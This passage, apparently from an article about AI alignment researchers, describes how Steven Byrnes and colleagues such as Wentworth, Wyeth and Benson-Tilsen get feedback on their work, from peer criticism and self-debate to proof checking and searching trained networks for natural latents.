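Byrnes compared his neuroscience work in 2024 to zipping down a street, and his alignment work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. Neuroscientists can check their ideas against a lot of existing data, and they know an answer exists because the brain works somehow. Nobody can run experiments on a brain-like AGI yet, and alignment might have no solution. Byrnes's plan for 2026 includes trying to prove that it has none, if that turns out to be true.

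For now, Byrnes relies largely on criticism. After his colleague Seth Herd found a mistake in a draft of his work on social drives, Byrnes rethought and rewrote all of it. He also writes debates in which he argues as both an optimist and a pessimist. These methods can find contradictions, but a consistent theory can still be wrong about the world. He eventually wants to list every assumption in his plan with a way to test each one, but says he is still very far from that.

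The others have better feedback on parts of their work. Wentworth and Wyeth can check a proof, though that won't show whether the theorem describes a real AI. Researchers could also look for Wentworth's natural latents in existing networks, and if different networks had very different concepts, that would cast serious doubt on his hypothesis. Benson-Tilsen can check whether a genetic score predicts the test results of people alive today, but he would have to wait decades to learn whether the children became better alignment researchers.
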